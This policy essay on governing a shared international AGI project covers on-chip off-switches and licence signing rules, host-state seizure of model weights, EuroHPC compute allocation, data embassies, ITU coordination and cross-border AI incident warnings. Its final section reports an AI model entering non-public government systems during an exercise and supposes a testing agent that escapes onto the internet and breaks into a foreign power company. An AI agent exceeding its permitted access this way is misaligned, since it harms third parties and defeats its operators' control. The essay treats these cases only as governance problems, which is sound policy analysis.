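The simplest way to shut off computing is to have an operator close an account or cut the power to a building. This works today, but only as long as the operator obeys the members and not the host state. A switch inside the chips would work even if the staff sided with the host state.

Ansari reviews several designs. In one by James Petrie, thousands of small security circuits sit across the chip, and each controls a part the chip needs. Every circuit has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip starts making errors and becomes useless until someone sends a new licence with a valid digital signature. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would cut a chip without a licence to 1% of its normal speed. A third puts a separate security processor in a sealed case with the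 chip and destroys tiny fuses if anyone opens the case.

None of these is ready for use against a government. Ansari uses published research to rate how close 20 kinds of hardware control are to working.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' usage records and account closures, inspections of data centres, rough monitoring of electricity use, export controls |
| Near term | Registers of chips, identity checks on customers, software that checks a chip's location |
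| Needs research | Counters for calculations on the chip, proof of what a training run did, built-in off-switches, disabling chips remotely |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Location checks are the most promising of the near-term tools. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. Members could use these checks to detect whether someone had moved chips out of a shared site, but not whether the host had seized them on site.

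Approval by several governments for each large training run is the control that a joint project would need most, and it is the least developed. Ansari found no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what happens when a government fails to reply. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip controls would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. A project that starts before then has to rely on inspectors, its operators and the division of chips between countries.

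### Who may press the switch

MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could use the off-switches alone. The answer matters more than the technology.

| Rule | Who can stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any founder may stop them | One government | It cuts off everyone over an unrelated dispute |
| Each new licence needs six signatures | Four governments that refuse to sign | Deadlock, or a cyberattack on four capitals |
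| A stop order needs six signatures | Six governments | The host and three friends keep the chips running |

The rule that lets any founder act is the safest against a takeover by the host, since the host can't win over or threaten all eight partners at once. It is also the easiest to misuse. New Zealand could shut down a service that hospitals and banks in dozens of countries relied on, and so could a foreign hacker with New Zealand's key. The threat alone would give a government the kind of power over users that the United States has used against foreign banks.

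The licence rule is a reasonable compromise because the chips stop by default unless six governments agree, but it is hard to decide how long each licence should last. If licences last a month, a host that seizes the site the day after a renewal can use the chips for almost a month. If they last an hour, a broken cable or a public holiday could stop the whole project. The members could choose short licences for training new frontier models, where a pause of a few days does little harm, and longer ones for models that the public already uses.

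If Nvidia built off-switches into every chip it sold, whoever signed the licences could disable data centres around the world, including those that allies had bought for themselves. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones and notes that even the IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. The allies would therefore have good reason to insist that only the project's own chips have the switches, or that several governments sign the licences for every chip.

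### If the host state seizes the site

Suppose American soldiers enter the project's largest data centre in Texas, on orders from a president who has decided that the United States should control AGI alone. They control the ground, the power supply and the staff. The stored copies of the weights stay unreadable without the allies' shares of the key. The immediate problem is the copy in use, which is two terabytes. The soldiers could transfer it over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour, or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. A switch that stops the chips when the monthly licence expires would act far too late to prevent this.

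Once the host government has the weights, the off-switches lose most of their value. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the US government could run the stolen model on ordinary chips that have no locks. If the Canadian government took the weights of a frontier model, it would have far fewer other chips, and a working off-switch would leave it little compute to run the model on. Shared off-switches therefore restrain a small host much better than they restrain the United States, the country the allies most need to restrain. At the American sites, keeping the weights unreadable matters more than being able to stop the chips.

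A state also has better tools for breaking the locks than a company or a criminal group. It can use specialised laboratory equipment to open a chip, read its secrets and alter its circuits. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, and that a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture is the greater danger. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government might be able to obtain such a weakness before the project opened. The allies could ask for security circuits with published designs and cut open a random sample of the finished chips to check that they match those designs.

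Ansari argues that such controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with nuclear sites. This standard makes sense when a state wants to cheat in secret and keep the benefits of the treaty, but it doesn't help much against an open seizure, which everyone would notice anyway. By the time the other members had agreed on a response, the host might already be using the model to build a better one.

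The allies' best protection may be the machines on their own territory. If they host half the chips, hold encrypted copies of every model and can recover the key without the United States, they can continue the project at half capacity after an American seizure. This gives them a reason to prefer MacAskill's simple six-of-nine lock to one that requires an American key. If the lock required an American key, a takeover would leave the allies with data centres full of chips and encrypted files that they could not open.

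## Who may use shared capacity, at what price and under whose law

The members of a shared data centre have to settle who gets machine time and what they pay for it, and they would argue about this far more often than about seizures.

### Five ways to divide 100 units

Suppose three states own a facility that offers 100 units of machine time a year. The large state paid $600 million, the middle one $300 million and the small one $100 million. If they divide the time in proportion to investment, they get 60, 30 and 10 units.

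They could instead sell the time to whoever will pay. At $1 million per unit, users in the large state want 90 units, those in the middle state 50 and those in the small state 20. That adds up to 160 units, but the facility has only 100, so it raises its price. At $2 million, they want 70, 28 and 2, which adds up to 100.

Under a merit rule, a panel of scientists ranks projects without regard to nationality. If each project takes 10 units, the best ten get time. Five might come from the large state, four from the middle one and one from the small one.

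To allocate the facility's time according to need, the members have to measure what each of them lacks. Suppose the large state needs 240 units and has 200 at home, the middle one needs 110 and has 50, and the small one needs 105 and has 5. They lack 40, 60 and 100 units, and the facility can cover half of this total, so each state gets half of what it lacks.

| Rule | Large state | Middle state | Small state |
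|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| Scientific merit | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Need | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Equal national quota | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The small state can make money under the payment rule, even though the rule looks worst for it, because the owners also share $200 million in fees. If they divide the fees in proportion to investment, the small state receives $20 million, while its users pay only $4 million. Intelsat's uniform charges and returns on capital worked in a similar way. However, the small state's researchers still get only two units.

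Allocation by need is the hardest rule to run, because every member has a reason to exaggerate. It also penalises states that build their own capacity. If the small state built 20 units of its own, its share of the facility would fall from 50 units to about 44. An equal quota avoids disputes over need, but the small state may not have 33 units of useful work, so it needs permission to sell or return what it can't use. Allocation by investment is the easiest rule to agree on, because each state knows what its money will buy, but it gives nothing to states that can't pay.

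### How EuroHPC divides its machines

EuroHPC combines several of these rules. It first divides each machine's time according to investment. Under the EU law that established EuroHPC, the European Union gets at most half of the time, or at most 35% on mid-range machines. The host state or group of states decides how to use the rest.

EuroHPC's governing board sets the rules for the Union's share of computing time. Public bodies, small companies developing new products, and larger companies working on EU-funded research use it for free. Other companies pay market prices and can have no more than 20% of the Union's time. On a machine where the Union has half the time, paying customers therefore get at most a tenth of the total.

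Most users who pay nothing must make their results openly available in return, although small companies doing private work are exempt. The Union can ask for direct access in emergencies, or when it considers a case essential to its security and defence. Under the 2021 law, use of the machines was to focus on civilian applications, but the Council of the European Union left that phrase out of the version in force since January 2026.

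Most users pay nothing, so EuroHPC rations access through expert review and queues. Companies working on AI apply through its "AI factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with advice and training. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories Access Calls* sets out three routes for these companies. Scientists have other routes. Computing time is measured in GPU hours (hours on one graphics chip) or node hours. A node is one computer, usually with four such chips.

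| Route | Intended users | Amount | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | Small trials | In order of application, with access in two working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months | In order of application, with approval in four working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with larger AI models | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Evaluation after two deadlines a month |
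| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours over six months | Expert review, about a month |
| Regular | All fields of science, industry and the public sector | Large allocations for a year | Expert ranking after two deadlines a year |

The amounts for science come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4I, a Czech centre that hosts one of the machines. *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from LUMI, the host of a large machine in Finland, confirms that the three access routes for companies are free for small AI firms and that other companies pay.

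Ranking projects carefully takes time. For the Regular route, EuroHPC JU (2025) promised access within four months of a deadline, but its timetable had applicants for the 5 September 2025 deadline starting work on 15 February 2026, more than five months later. A start-up would struggle to plan around that delay, which is presumably why the company routes are faster. The fastest of them don't compare projects, so a mediocre project can get computing time before a better one that applies a day later.

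Nationality matters less at EuroHPC's supercomputers than at most shared facilities. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the EU's share of computing time on machines bought after 2020 is open to users in EU countries and in countries associated with certain EU funding programmes. For older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Britain, Israel, Ukraine and Tunisia, the only African country on the list. The board can admit users from anywhere else if it thinks this serves the EU's interests. It also monitors how much time each country's users get and can offer training where use falls behind, but it doesn't reserve time for any country.

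EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects by December 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025). That is about 62,000 per project. By July 2026 it had deployed 12 supercomputers and was setting up 19 AI factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Some users don't have to compete for time in the ordinary way. In October 2026, for example, the board endorsed the choice of Destination Earth, which simulates the planet's climate, to receive time in 2027 and 2028. The list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* also shows that the board was still trying to buy a machine mainly for industry, cancelling one tender in November and approving another.

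These allocations are generous for research but tiny for frontier AI. A full Fast Lane award is enough to run about 23 chips for three months. In an earlier competition, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU hours. If the highest estimate of its training compute is right, training GPT-6 Astra would take about 650 million GPU hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. The ADR Association (2025), a European industry group for AI and robotics, expected the largest AI factories to have around 25,000 advanced chips each. If those chips matched the H100, the Union's half of such a site would take about six years to complete that training run. EuroHPC's rules work for thousands of modest projects, but a joint frontier project would need a different rule because one training run could occupy the whole facility for months.

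### What MacAskill offers countries outside the project

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes a project that would do frontier training for all its members at once. Non-member countries in good standing would receive free equity. They could also trade in AI and use the project's models in restricted form, as long as they kept to the training limit and stayed at peace with the members. The members would exclude all other countries from any AI-related trade.

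The benefits are partly a matter of fairness, but Forethought also presents them as a way to discourage non-members from stealing model weights, spying, or racing ahead with poor safety. A country that already benefits from the project has less to gain by undermining it.

The free equity is a weak incentive for the countries that matter most. If the project raised $1 trillion and all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified for the 10% set aside for them, each would get shares worth about $300 million, at the price investors paid, from the half divided equally. The other half depends on population. In total, India would receive about $11 billion, or $8 per person, and France about $0.8 billion. Tuvalu would receive roughly $30,000 per person.

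Tuvalu can't train a frontier model, so it loses nothing by giving up the right to build one. France has AI companies and plenty of nuclear power, and $0.8 billion is poor compensation for giving up the same right. The formula favours small countries, but the danger of theft or racing comes from countries with skilled engineers and large data centres.

For France, the threat of losing AI-related trade would matter much more than the shares. That makes the offer an example of conditional access, with the members controlling a chokepoint. It would probably work on countries that need the project's models or chips and have no other supplier. The threat would be weaker against China, which has its own chips and models. A country that accepted could also become more vulnerable over time, because the more its hospitals and companies relied on the project's models, the more it would be harmed by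 losing its good standing.

### Countries with little compute

For most countries, the alternative to shared capacity is renting from foreign companies. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, report that the United States and China attract around 65% of global AI investment. They argue that other countries can't quickly build their own capacity, because permits for land and power can take years. Even in Britain, the reported wait for a grid connection is about eight to ten years.

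Shared capacity would let a country start small and pay for more as its needs grow, without investing heavily in chips that may soon be out of date. But Li and Mueller concede that sharing isn't automatically cheaper or safer, and that it can create new forms of dependence. Their case is strongest for countries that lack electricity or capital. A country that mainly lacks engineers would gain little from computing time until it had trained people to use it.

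*Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund for AI that would help pay for shared capacity. Donors could give computing time as well as money. The report also recommended a network of UN-affiliated centres that would offer compute, training data and expertise. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a fund of $3 billion, but his appeal did not commit anyone to contribute.

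If the $3 billion were fully funded and the UN spent all of it on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000 of them, about a fifteenth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 2, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The UN could do much more good by paying for time on existing machines and using it to adapt open-weight models to local languages or run them for public services.

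Most plans for regional centres are at the same stage. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would also need to find donors. On Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, Avinash Kothuri and Haakon Huynh describe a plan to write a legal and institutional framework for regionally shared compute. Their $23,000 budget covers research and meetings.

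EuroHPC has machines because it has a budget. The EU may contribute up to €4.1 billion, provided that the participating states at least match it. The EU's share alone is larger than the fund Guterres wants for developing countries. An African or Latin American group could easily copy EuroHPC's allocation rules, but it would lack a wealthy central budget to pay for half of each machine. It might do better to start by jointly buying computing time abroad, which would give it some bargaining power with cloud companies, and decide later whether to build a regional facility.

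### Data embassies

When the university group from Seoul trains a model at the hypothetical shared data centre in Canada, it comes under several legal systems. Canadian law applies to the site, and South Korean law still applies to the university. If the operator is American, the US government can also give orders to the operator. Each government might demand the group's data, and one might require something that another prohibits.

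EuroHPC reduces this problem by putting one legal system above the others. EU law governs its agreement with each host, national law covers matters that EU law does not, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. Most groups of countries have no such common court, so they need a special agreement.

A data embassy, also called a digital embassy, is an agreement that lets one country keep data or run computers in another under its own law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its digital systems. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of essential government records in a protected data centre. If an attack or an invasion disabled the systems in Estonia, the government could restore them from those copies. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

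The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes a quicker method, in which the host changes its own law. Bahrain allows foreign law to apply to data in designated cloud facilities. A Saudi draft law would create three kinds of hub:

- a private hub, which operates only under the guest country's law
- an extended hub, where an operator or its customers can run work under the guest country's law
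- a virtual hub, a shared facility where foreign law applies to the foreign work

A host country's own law is easier to pass than a treaty, but the host can repeal it without anyone else's consent. A treaty gives the guest government a firmer promise, and breaking it would damage the host's reputation with every other government that stores data there.

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum published a framework for such agreements, which it had drafted with governments, companies and others. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. Under the framework, governments should log every request for access by the host, keep their work portable and practise moving it elsewhere. They should also have the right to encrypt their data without giving an intermediary the keys. The framework also suggests protecting guests' capacity for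 a set period, so that a surge in the host's own demand can't push them off the machines.

The framework is non-binding. It warns that sanctions and diplomatic disputes can interrupt access, and it advises governments to settle disclosure rules in advance. It doesn't work through what happens when the cloud company's home government, which has signed no agreement, sends the company an order.

### Does legal immunity hold?

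Immunity protects best against a host government that wants to read the data. Under its treaty with Estonia, Luxembourg may not send officials into the protected rooms without Estonia's consent, and its courts cannot order a search of the servers. Luxembourg could violate the treaty, since Estonia has no police nearby to keep Luxembourg's out. But Luxembourg is a small financial centre that earns money by storing other people's data, so it has good reasons to comply.

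A treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg doesn't bind the United States, so it can't block a US order to an American company. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, providers under US jurisdiction must hand over data they control if they receive a valid order, even if they store it abroad. They can challenge the order in an American court, but the server's location is not a defence by itself. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had not yet happened.

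Whether the United States can obtain another country's data through a legal order depends on who controls the machines and the encryption keys. If Estonian officials run Estonia's own servers and hold the only keys, there is no company that the United States can order to hand over the data. If an American cloud company runs the servers, Estonia can still encrypt its stored records so that the company has only unreadable files to hand over. Encryption works for backups but less well for AI, because a model and its data have to be readable while the model runs.

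Immunity gives even less protection against a shutdown. A host government can cut the electricity or cables without entering the building, and the cloud company's home government doesn't need to go near it. The International Criminal Court's agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises and archives inviolable. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Dutch immunity did not help Khan, because the sanctions concerned an American company's dealings with him and nobody had to enter the court. The withdrawal of Fable 5 worked the same way. A data embassy in Luxembourg would not have kept the model running for an Estonian ministry that used it through Anthropic's service.

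A country can protect itself better by owning the machines, employing an operator from a country it trusts and keeping a second site under another government. But a country that went abroad because it couldn't afford a data centre at home may not be able to afford these measures either. Estonia's position is easier because its working systems are in Estonia and Luxembourg holds only copies. If Luxembourg closed the site, Estonia would lose a backup. A country that ran its hospitals' AI abroad and had no capacity at home would lose the service the day its host closed the site.

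## Coordinating networks without owning them

Governments can also agree on rules for a network without owning any of its equipment. The ITU started this way in 1865, when European states wanted to send telegrams across their borders. It now coordinates radio frequencies, satellite orbits and technical standards. A state that joins keeps control of its own equipment, so it has little to lose, and almost every country is now a member (194 states).

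### How a state claims a frequency and an orbit

Two satellites that send signals to the same area on the same frequency can interfere with each other. To prevent this, the ITU's members have agreed on the Radio Regulations, which bind all of them, according to the ITU's *Questions of a general nature*. These rules divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting and aviation and set out how to claim a frequency.

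Suppose that a South Korean company wants to put a communications satellite above the equator. Only governments can file claims, so South Korea does it for the company. SatNews (2026) describes a process with four steps:

1. **Filing.** South Korea tells the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau which orbit and frequencies the satellite will use, and the bureau publishes the details.
2. **Coordination.** Other governments have four months to object. If Japan has an earlier claim nearby, the two countries negotiate. The new satellite might send a weaker signal towards Japan or use other channels.
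3. **Notification.** South Korea submits the final technical details, which the bureau checks against the rules.
4. **Recording.** The bureau enters the frequencies in its master register. From then on, other governments must take them into account when they assign frequencies of their own.

According to Via Satellite's *Navigating International Radio Regulations* (2004), the bureau accepts any filing that meets some minimum requirements, even if the planned satellite conflicts with another network, and leaves the governments to resolve the conflict. Since earlier claims usually have priority, states have filed for many satellites that they might never launch.

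The members responded by setting deadlines. A claim expires if no satellite is using the frequencies within seven years of filing. Large constellations must also meet later targets that the ITU adopted in 2019. A state that files for 1,000 satellites must have 100 in orbit within nine years of filing, 500 within twelve and all of them within fourteen.

A first come, first served rule favours countries that already have space companies, so for some frequency bands the members have agreed on plans that reserve capacity for every country, including those without a satellite.

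### What the ITU can enforce

The ITU's main power is over its register. It can refuse to record a claim, and it can cancel one that has expired. This matters because investors have little reason to pay for a satellite if others may freely interfere with its signals. But the ITU can't fine an operator or switch off a transmitter, so it depends on governments to control the companies they license. Intelsat could refuse to connect an antenna because it owned the satellites.

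SpaceX's Starlink satellites serve terminals that people have smuggled into Iran, where the service has no licence. After Iran complained, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which rules on disputes, asked the United States and Norway in October 2023 to have the terminals disabled immediately. De Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* explains that those two countries had filed Starlink's claims with the ITU.

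Iran told the ITU board that it lacked the equipment to find all the terminals itself. According to the ITU, Norway did not reply to one of the board's requests, and the United States argued that the board was exceeding its mandate. The United States wanted Iranians to have internet access that their government could not censor, so it had no interest in helping. The dispute was still on the board's agenda in 2026.

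Other complaints have dragged on. France and Sweden accused Russia of jamming satellites that carry Ukrainian broadcasts, and Advanced Television reported no sign of a solution after months of effort at the ITU. Italy's neighbours have long complained that Italian stations interfere with their radio broadcasts. The bureau brought the countries together in October 2025, but the ITU board found no improvement in FM radio. Unlike Russia, Italy isn't trying to harm anyone, but to fix the problem it would have to take frequencies away from its own stations for the benefit of listeners abroad.

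These cases are a biased sample, because the board hears about the conflicts that governments couldn't settle between themselves. Thousands of satellites operate without such disputes, since an operator that causes interference usually suffers from it too.

### Internet names and the Dubai split

Governments have much less formal power over internet names. When someone visits a website whose address ends in .com, their computer may first have to consult the root zone, a list of where to find the directory for each ending. If someone removed .fr from this list, most of the world would gradually lose the ability to reach .fr websites by name, even though their servers were still running.

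The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, manages the list of top-level internet domains, such as .com. From 1998 it did so under a contract with the US government, and the Department of Commerce had to approve each change. Other governments objected to one country having a veto over everyone's domains. The United States let the contract expire at the end of September 2016, and oversight passed to a community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments. The governments have an advisory committee, but ICANN's board can reject its advice.

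Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that the change undercut accusations that Washington controlled the internet. She managed the transition for the US government, so she is not a neutral judge. ICANN is still an American organisation, subject to American courts and sanctions law. But its independence mattered in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to remove Russia's domains and it refused, saying it should not take sides.

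Governments had fought over the ITU's role four years before the contract ended. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty from 1988, when state monopolies ran most telephone networks. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more authority over the internet, including its names and addresses. They could reasonably ask why an American organisation under contract to the US government should manage a system that every country used. The United States and its allies feared that authoritarian governments would use a treaty to justify censorship.

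The Dubai conference dropped the proposal on names and addresses. The final treaty still had clauses on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and a separate non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in discussions about the internet. Of the 144 states that could have signed, 89 did. The other 55 included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most European countries. The 1988 treaty still applies to states that rejected the new one, so ITU members no longer share one set of rules.

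### The Doha conference of 2026

The ITU's members met again in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, for the conference that sets its work programme every four years. Delegates from 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They agreed to support international AI standards, help developing countries acquire AI skills, and cooperate on making cables and satellite networks more resilient. They also passed the first resolution on communications for missions to the Moon.

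These agreements mostly direct the ITU's own work. They don't oblige a company to follow an AI standard or a government to repair a cable. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) had predicted no changes to the ITU's founding treaties, so states could sign without taking on the kind of obligations that divided them in Dubai.

Before the conference, some states wanted to reopen negotiations on the 1988 and 2012 treaties, while others wanted to stop reviewing them. Two days before the opening, African governments proposed changes to the review process, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that promotes an open internet, opposed new negotiations because they might repeat the Dubai split.

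The other dispute was over the ITU's resolution on AI. The United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution and prohibiting the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* contrasts this with modest proposals from Australia, from African, Arab and European states, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

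The ITU published its closing announcement on 27 November under the heading "Governments achieve consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications" (ITU, *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*). The ITU did not explain how either dispute ended, and it restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the list of agreed priorities, which does not include a new treaty conference. The ITU would probably have announced one, so the states that wanted to reopen negotiations probably failed. The list also covers AI standards and skills but not AI regulation, which is consistent with the American proposal but also with a compromise that left the old resolution largely unchanged.

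### Who owns submarine cables

Private companies own most of the cables that connect the continents, often in groups. Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish-controlled company Telxius built MAREA, the transatlantic cable whose capacity an intercontinental training run could easily fill. Google owns some cables outright, including Dunant, between the United States and France. The owners of 2Africa, which runs around Africa, include Meta, Orange, Vodafone and China Mobile, so a Chinese state-owned company shares a cable with an American private one. The members of such a group typically split the cost and divide the capacity, and states could share a data centre in much the same way.

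Governments decide where cables may come ashore, so they can block a connection without owning any of the network. Google and Meta planned a cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, but in 2020 American officials recommended refusing permission for the Hong Kong connection on security grounds. The companies dropped that connection and used the cable's branches to Taiwan and the Philippines instead.

Governments have agreed that any state may lay cables on the high seas and that each state must punish ships under its flag that break them deliberately or through negligence. Enforcement is weak if the flag state does little. The tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, was suspected of dragging its anchor across five cables between Finland and its neighbours in December 2024. Finland seized the ship, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against its officers because the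 damage had happened outside Finnish waters.

The ITU says it has a 42-member advisory body on cable resilience. The body can spread good practice, such as faster permits for repair ships, which is useful because fishing gear and anchors accidentally cause most cable faults. But it can't order a navy to patrol or a flag state to prosecute.

### Protocols and identifiers for AI agents

AI agents are programs that act online for their users, for instance by comparing train tickets and buying one. To do this, an agent has to exchange data with the railway's website, a calendar and a bank. If five kinds of agents each needed a separate connection to each of 20 services, developers would build 100 connections. With a common protocol, they would build only 25, one for each agent and each service.

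Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software. Sabbah and Uziel list Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare among the companies in the foundation. No government had to order these rivals to cooperate, because an agent is more useful if it works with everyone's services.

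The ITU followed in July 2026, when it announced a group to study AI agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body*. Such groups prepare material for standards committees, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law. If companies settle on a protocol before the committees act, the ITU may have little to do except endorse it. It could still help countries whose companies have no seat at the foundation to influence later versions.

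A protocol lets an agent communicate but doesn't necessarily reveal who is responsible for it. The agent also needs an identifier, such as a digitally signed name that links it to a company. Governments could organise these names much like internet domains. A central body would keep a list of national registries, France's registry would vouch for a start-up in Lyon, and the start-up would name its own agents. A bank in Seoul could then check the signature and know whom to contact if an agent tried to empty a customer's account.

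So far, no treaty requires agents to carry identifiers, and no international body manages such identifiers as ICANN manages domains. A registry would create a chokepoint. If France's registry removed the start-up, the start-up's agents would lose access to every service that requires identification, and if the central body removed France's registry, all French agents would lose that access. Before many businesses depend on the system, its founders would have to decide who can order a removal. They could follow ICANN, which refused to remove Russia's domains, and have the central body keep the list accurate and leave punishment to others.

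### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit gets almost continuous sunlight and needs no connection to a power grid, so some companies want to put data centres in space. Starcloud, a start-up that Nvidia supports, launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The ITU has hosted a discussion of the idea, but its members have not agreed on any rules specific to computing in orbit.

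The ITU's filing process could give other governments early notice of such projects. If the ITU's targets for large constellations applied to SpaceX's full plan, the company would need 100,000 satellites in orbit within nine years of the filing. But a filing covers radio signals and orbits, and doesn't have to include how many chips a satellite carries, who rents them or what they are used to train. Satellites can also exchange data by laser, which the Radio Regulations don't cover.

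A filing system for AI would therefore need its own form, on which a government could declare the number and type of chips, their operator and who can shut them down. The government would update the entry when any of this changed. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so an orbital data centre has something like a host state. That state couldn't send soldiers aboard, but it could give orders to the operator. Other governments would struggle to check the declaration, since inspectors can't visit a satellite to count its chips.

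### When weak enforcement is enough

A small example shows why the ITU's approach works for radio and would work less well for limits on AI training. Suppose two states each earn 10 from a satellite if they use different channels, and 2 if they use the same one. Once they have agreed who uses which channel, a state that switches to the other's channel cuts its own earnings from 10 to 2, so neither has to be forced to comply.

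Suppose the two states agree to limit the size of their training runs, and each gets a benefit of 10 while both comply. If one secretly trains a larger model, it gets 14 and the other gets 4. A state gains 4 by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 8 for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain. The ITU does not have inspectors or penalties to enforce such an agreement.

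Agent protocols resemble the first case. Identifiers fall in between, because honest companies want customers to recognise their agents, while fraudsters gain by hiding. Banks and shops could make identifiers worthwhile by refusing unidentified agents, without an international authority to catch offenders. Declarations of orbital or ground-based data centres are closer to the second case if they reveal something a government wants to hide.

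Wide membership also limits what the rules can contain. At the United Nations' review of internet policy in 2025, governments endorsed cooperation with companies and civil society, and made a discussion forum permanent. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* described the outcome as the minimum that adversaries could agree on. An AI treaty that needed the consent of all 194 ITU members would probably contain little that any large country disliked.

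National governments can add the missing enforcement by making registration a condition of a licence to operate, as they already do for satellites. For example, a country could refuse to connect an undeclared data centre to its power grid. This would work in countries that wanted the rule to succeed, but might not elsewhere. The United States was the government that could stop Starlink's service in Iran, and it wanted the service to continue. It would also be the government able to enforce registration for most of the world's AI compute.

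## Channels for AI warnings and monitoring data

Governments that can't agree on limits for AI may still want to warn each other about accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal company exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack. Officials in Beijing might well have made that mistake if the model had entered a Chinese military network.

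### One warning from detection to reply

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. Because of a configuration mistake, the agent reaches the open internet and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. The American engineers notice at two in the morning and stop the agent an hour later, but programs it left on the Chinese machines are still running.

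The company has to tell its own government first. Its engineers may need hours to work out what happened, and its lawyers may want to wait until they know who is liable. If the company keeps quiet, American officials have nothing to pass on, however good their link to Beijing is. A crisis channel between governments therefore depends on domestic rules for company reporting.

Someone in Washington then has to decide whether to tell Beijing. The warning would reveal what the model can do and might lead to a claim for damages. The decision could take all night if only the president can approve the warning. A duty officer could send it sooner but would need a rule for what is serious enough to report.

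Setting the threshold for a warning involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Suppose developers report 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which 5 are serious. A quick review that catches all 5 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 25 warnings, 20 of them false. After a year, the receiving office may stop waking staff when a warning arrives at night. A slower review that wrongly flags only 0.2% would produce about 7 warnings, 2 of them false, but the extra hours would give the programs more time to spread.

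The warning should tell the power company when the agent broke in, how to recognise its programs and whether the Americans have stopped it. It should also state that no government ordered the intrusion. Too much detail would show the reader how to repeat the attack. If both sides agree on a form in advance, they save time and avoid arguments over translation, such as whether a failed break-in counts as an incident.

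Beijing also has to know that the message is genuine, since a forged warning could trick the power company into shutting down healthy machines. The American office can sign the message with a secret digital key, and the Chinese office can check the signature with a matching public key exchanged in person. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. Signed text is also safer than a telephone call, because AI can imitate an official's voice.

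Someone at the receiving end has to be awake, understand the message and know whom to call. A warning that sits in a foreign ministry until morning doesn't help the power company's engineers, who are the only people who can clean the machines. The Chinese office should confirm immediately that it has received the message and respond to its content later.

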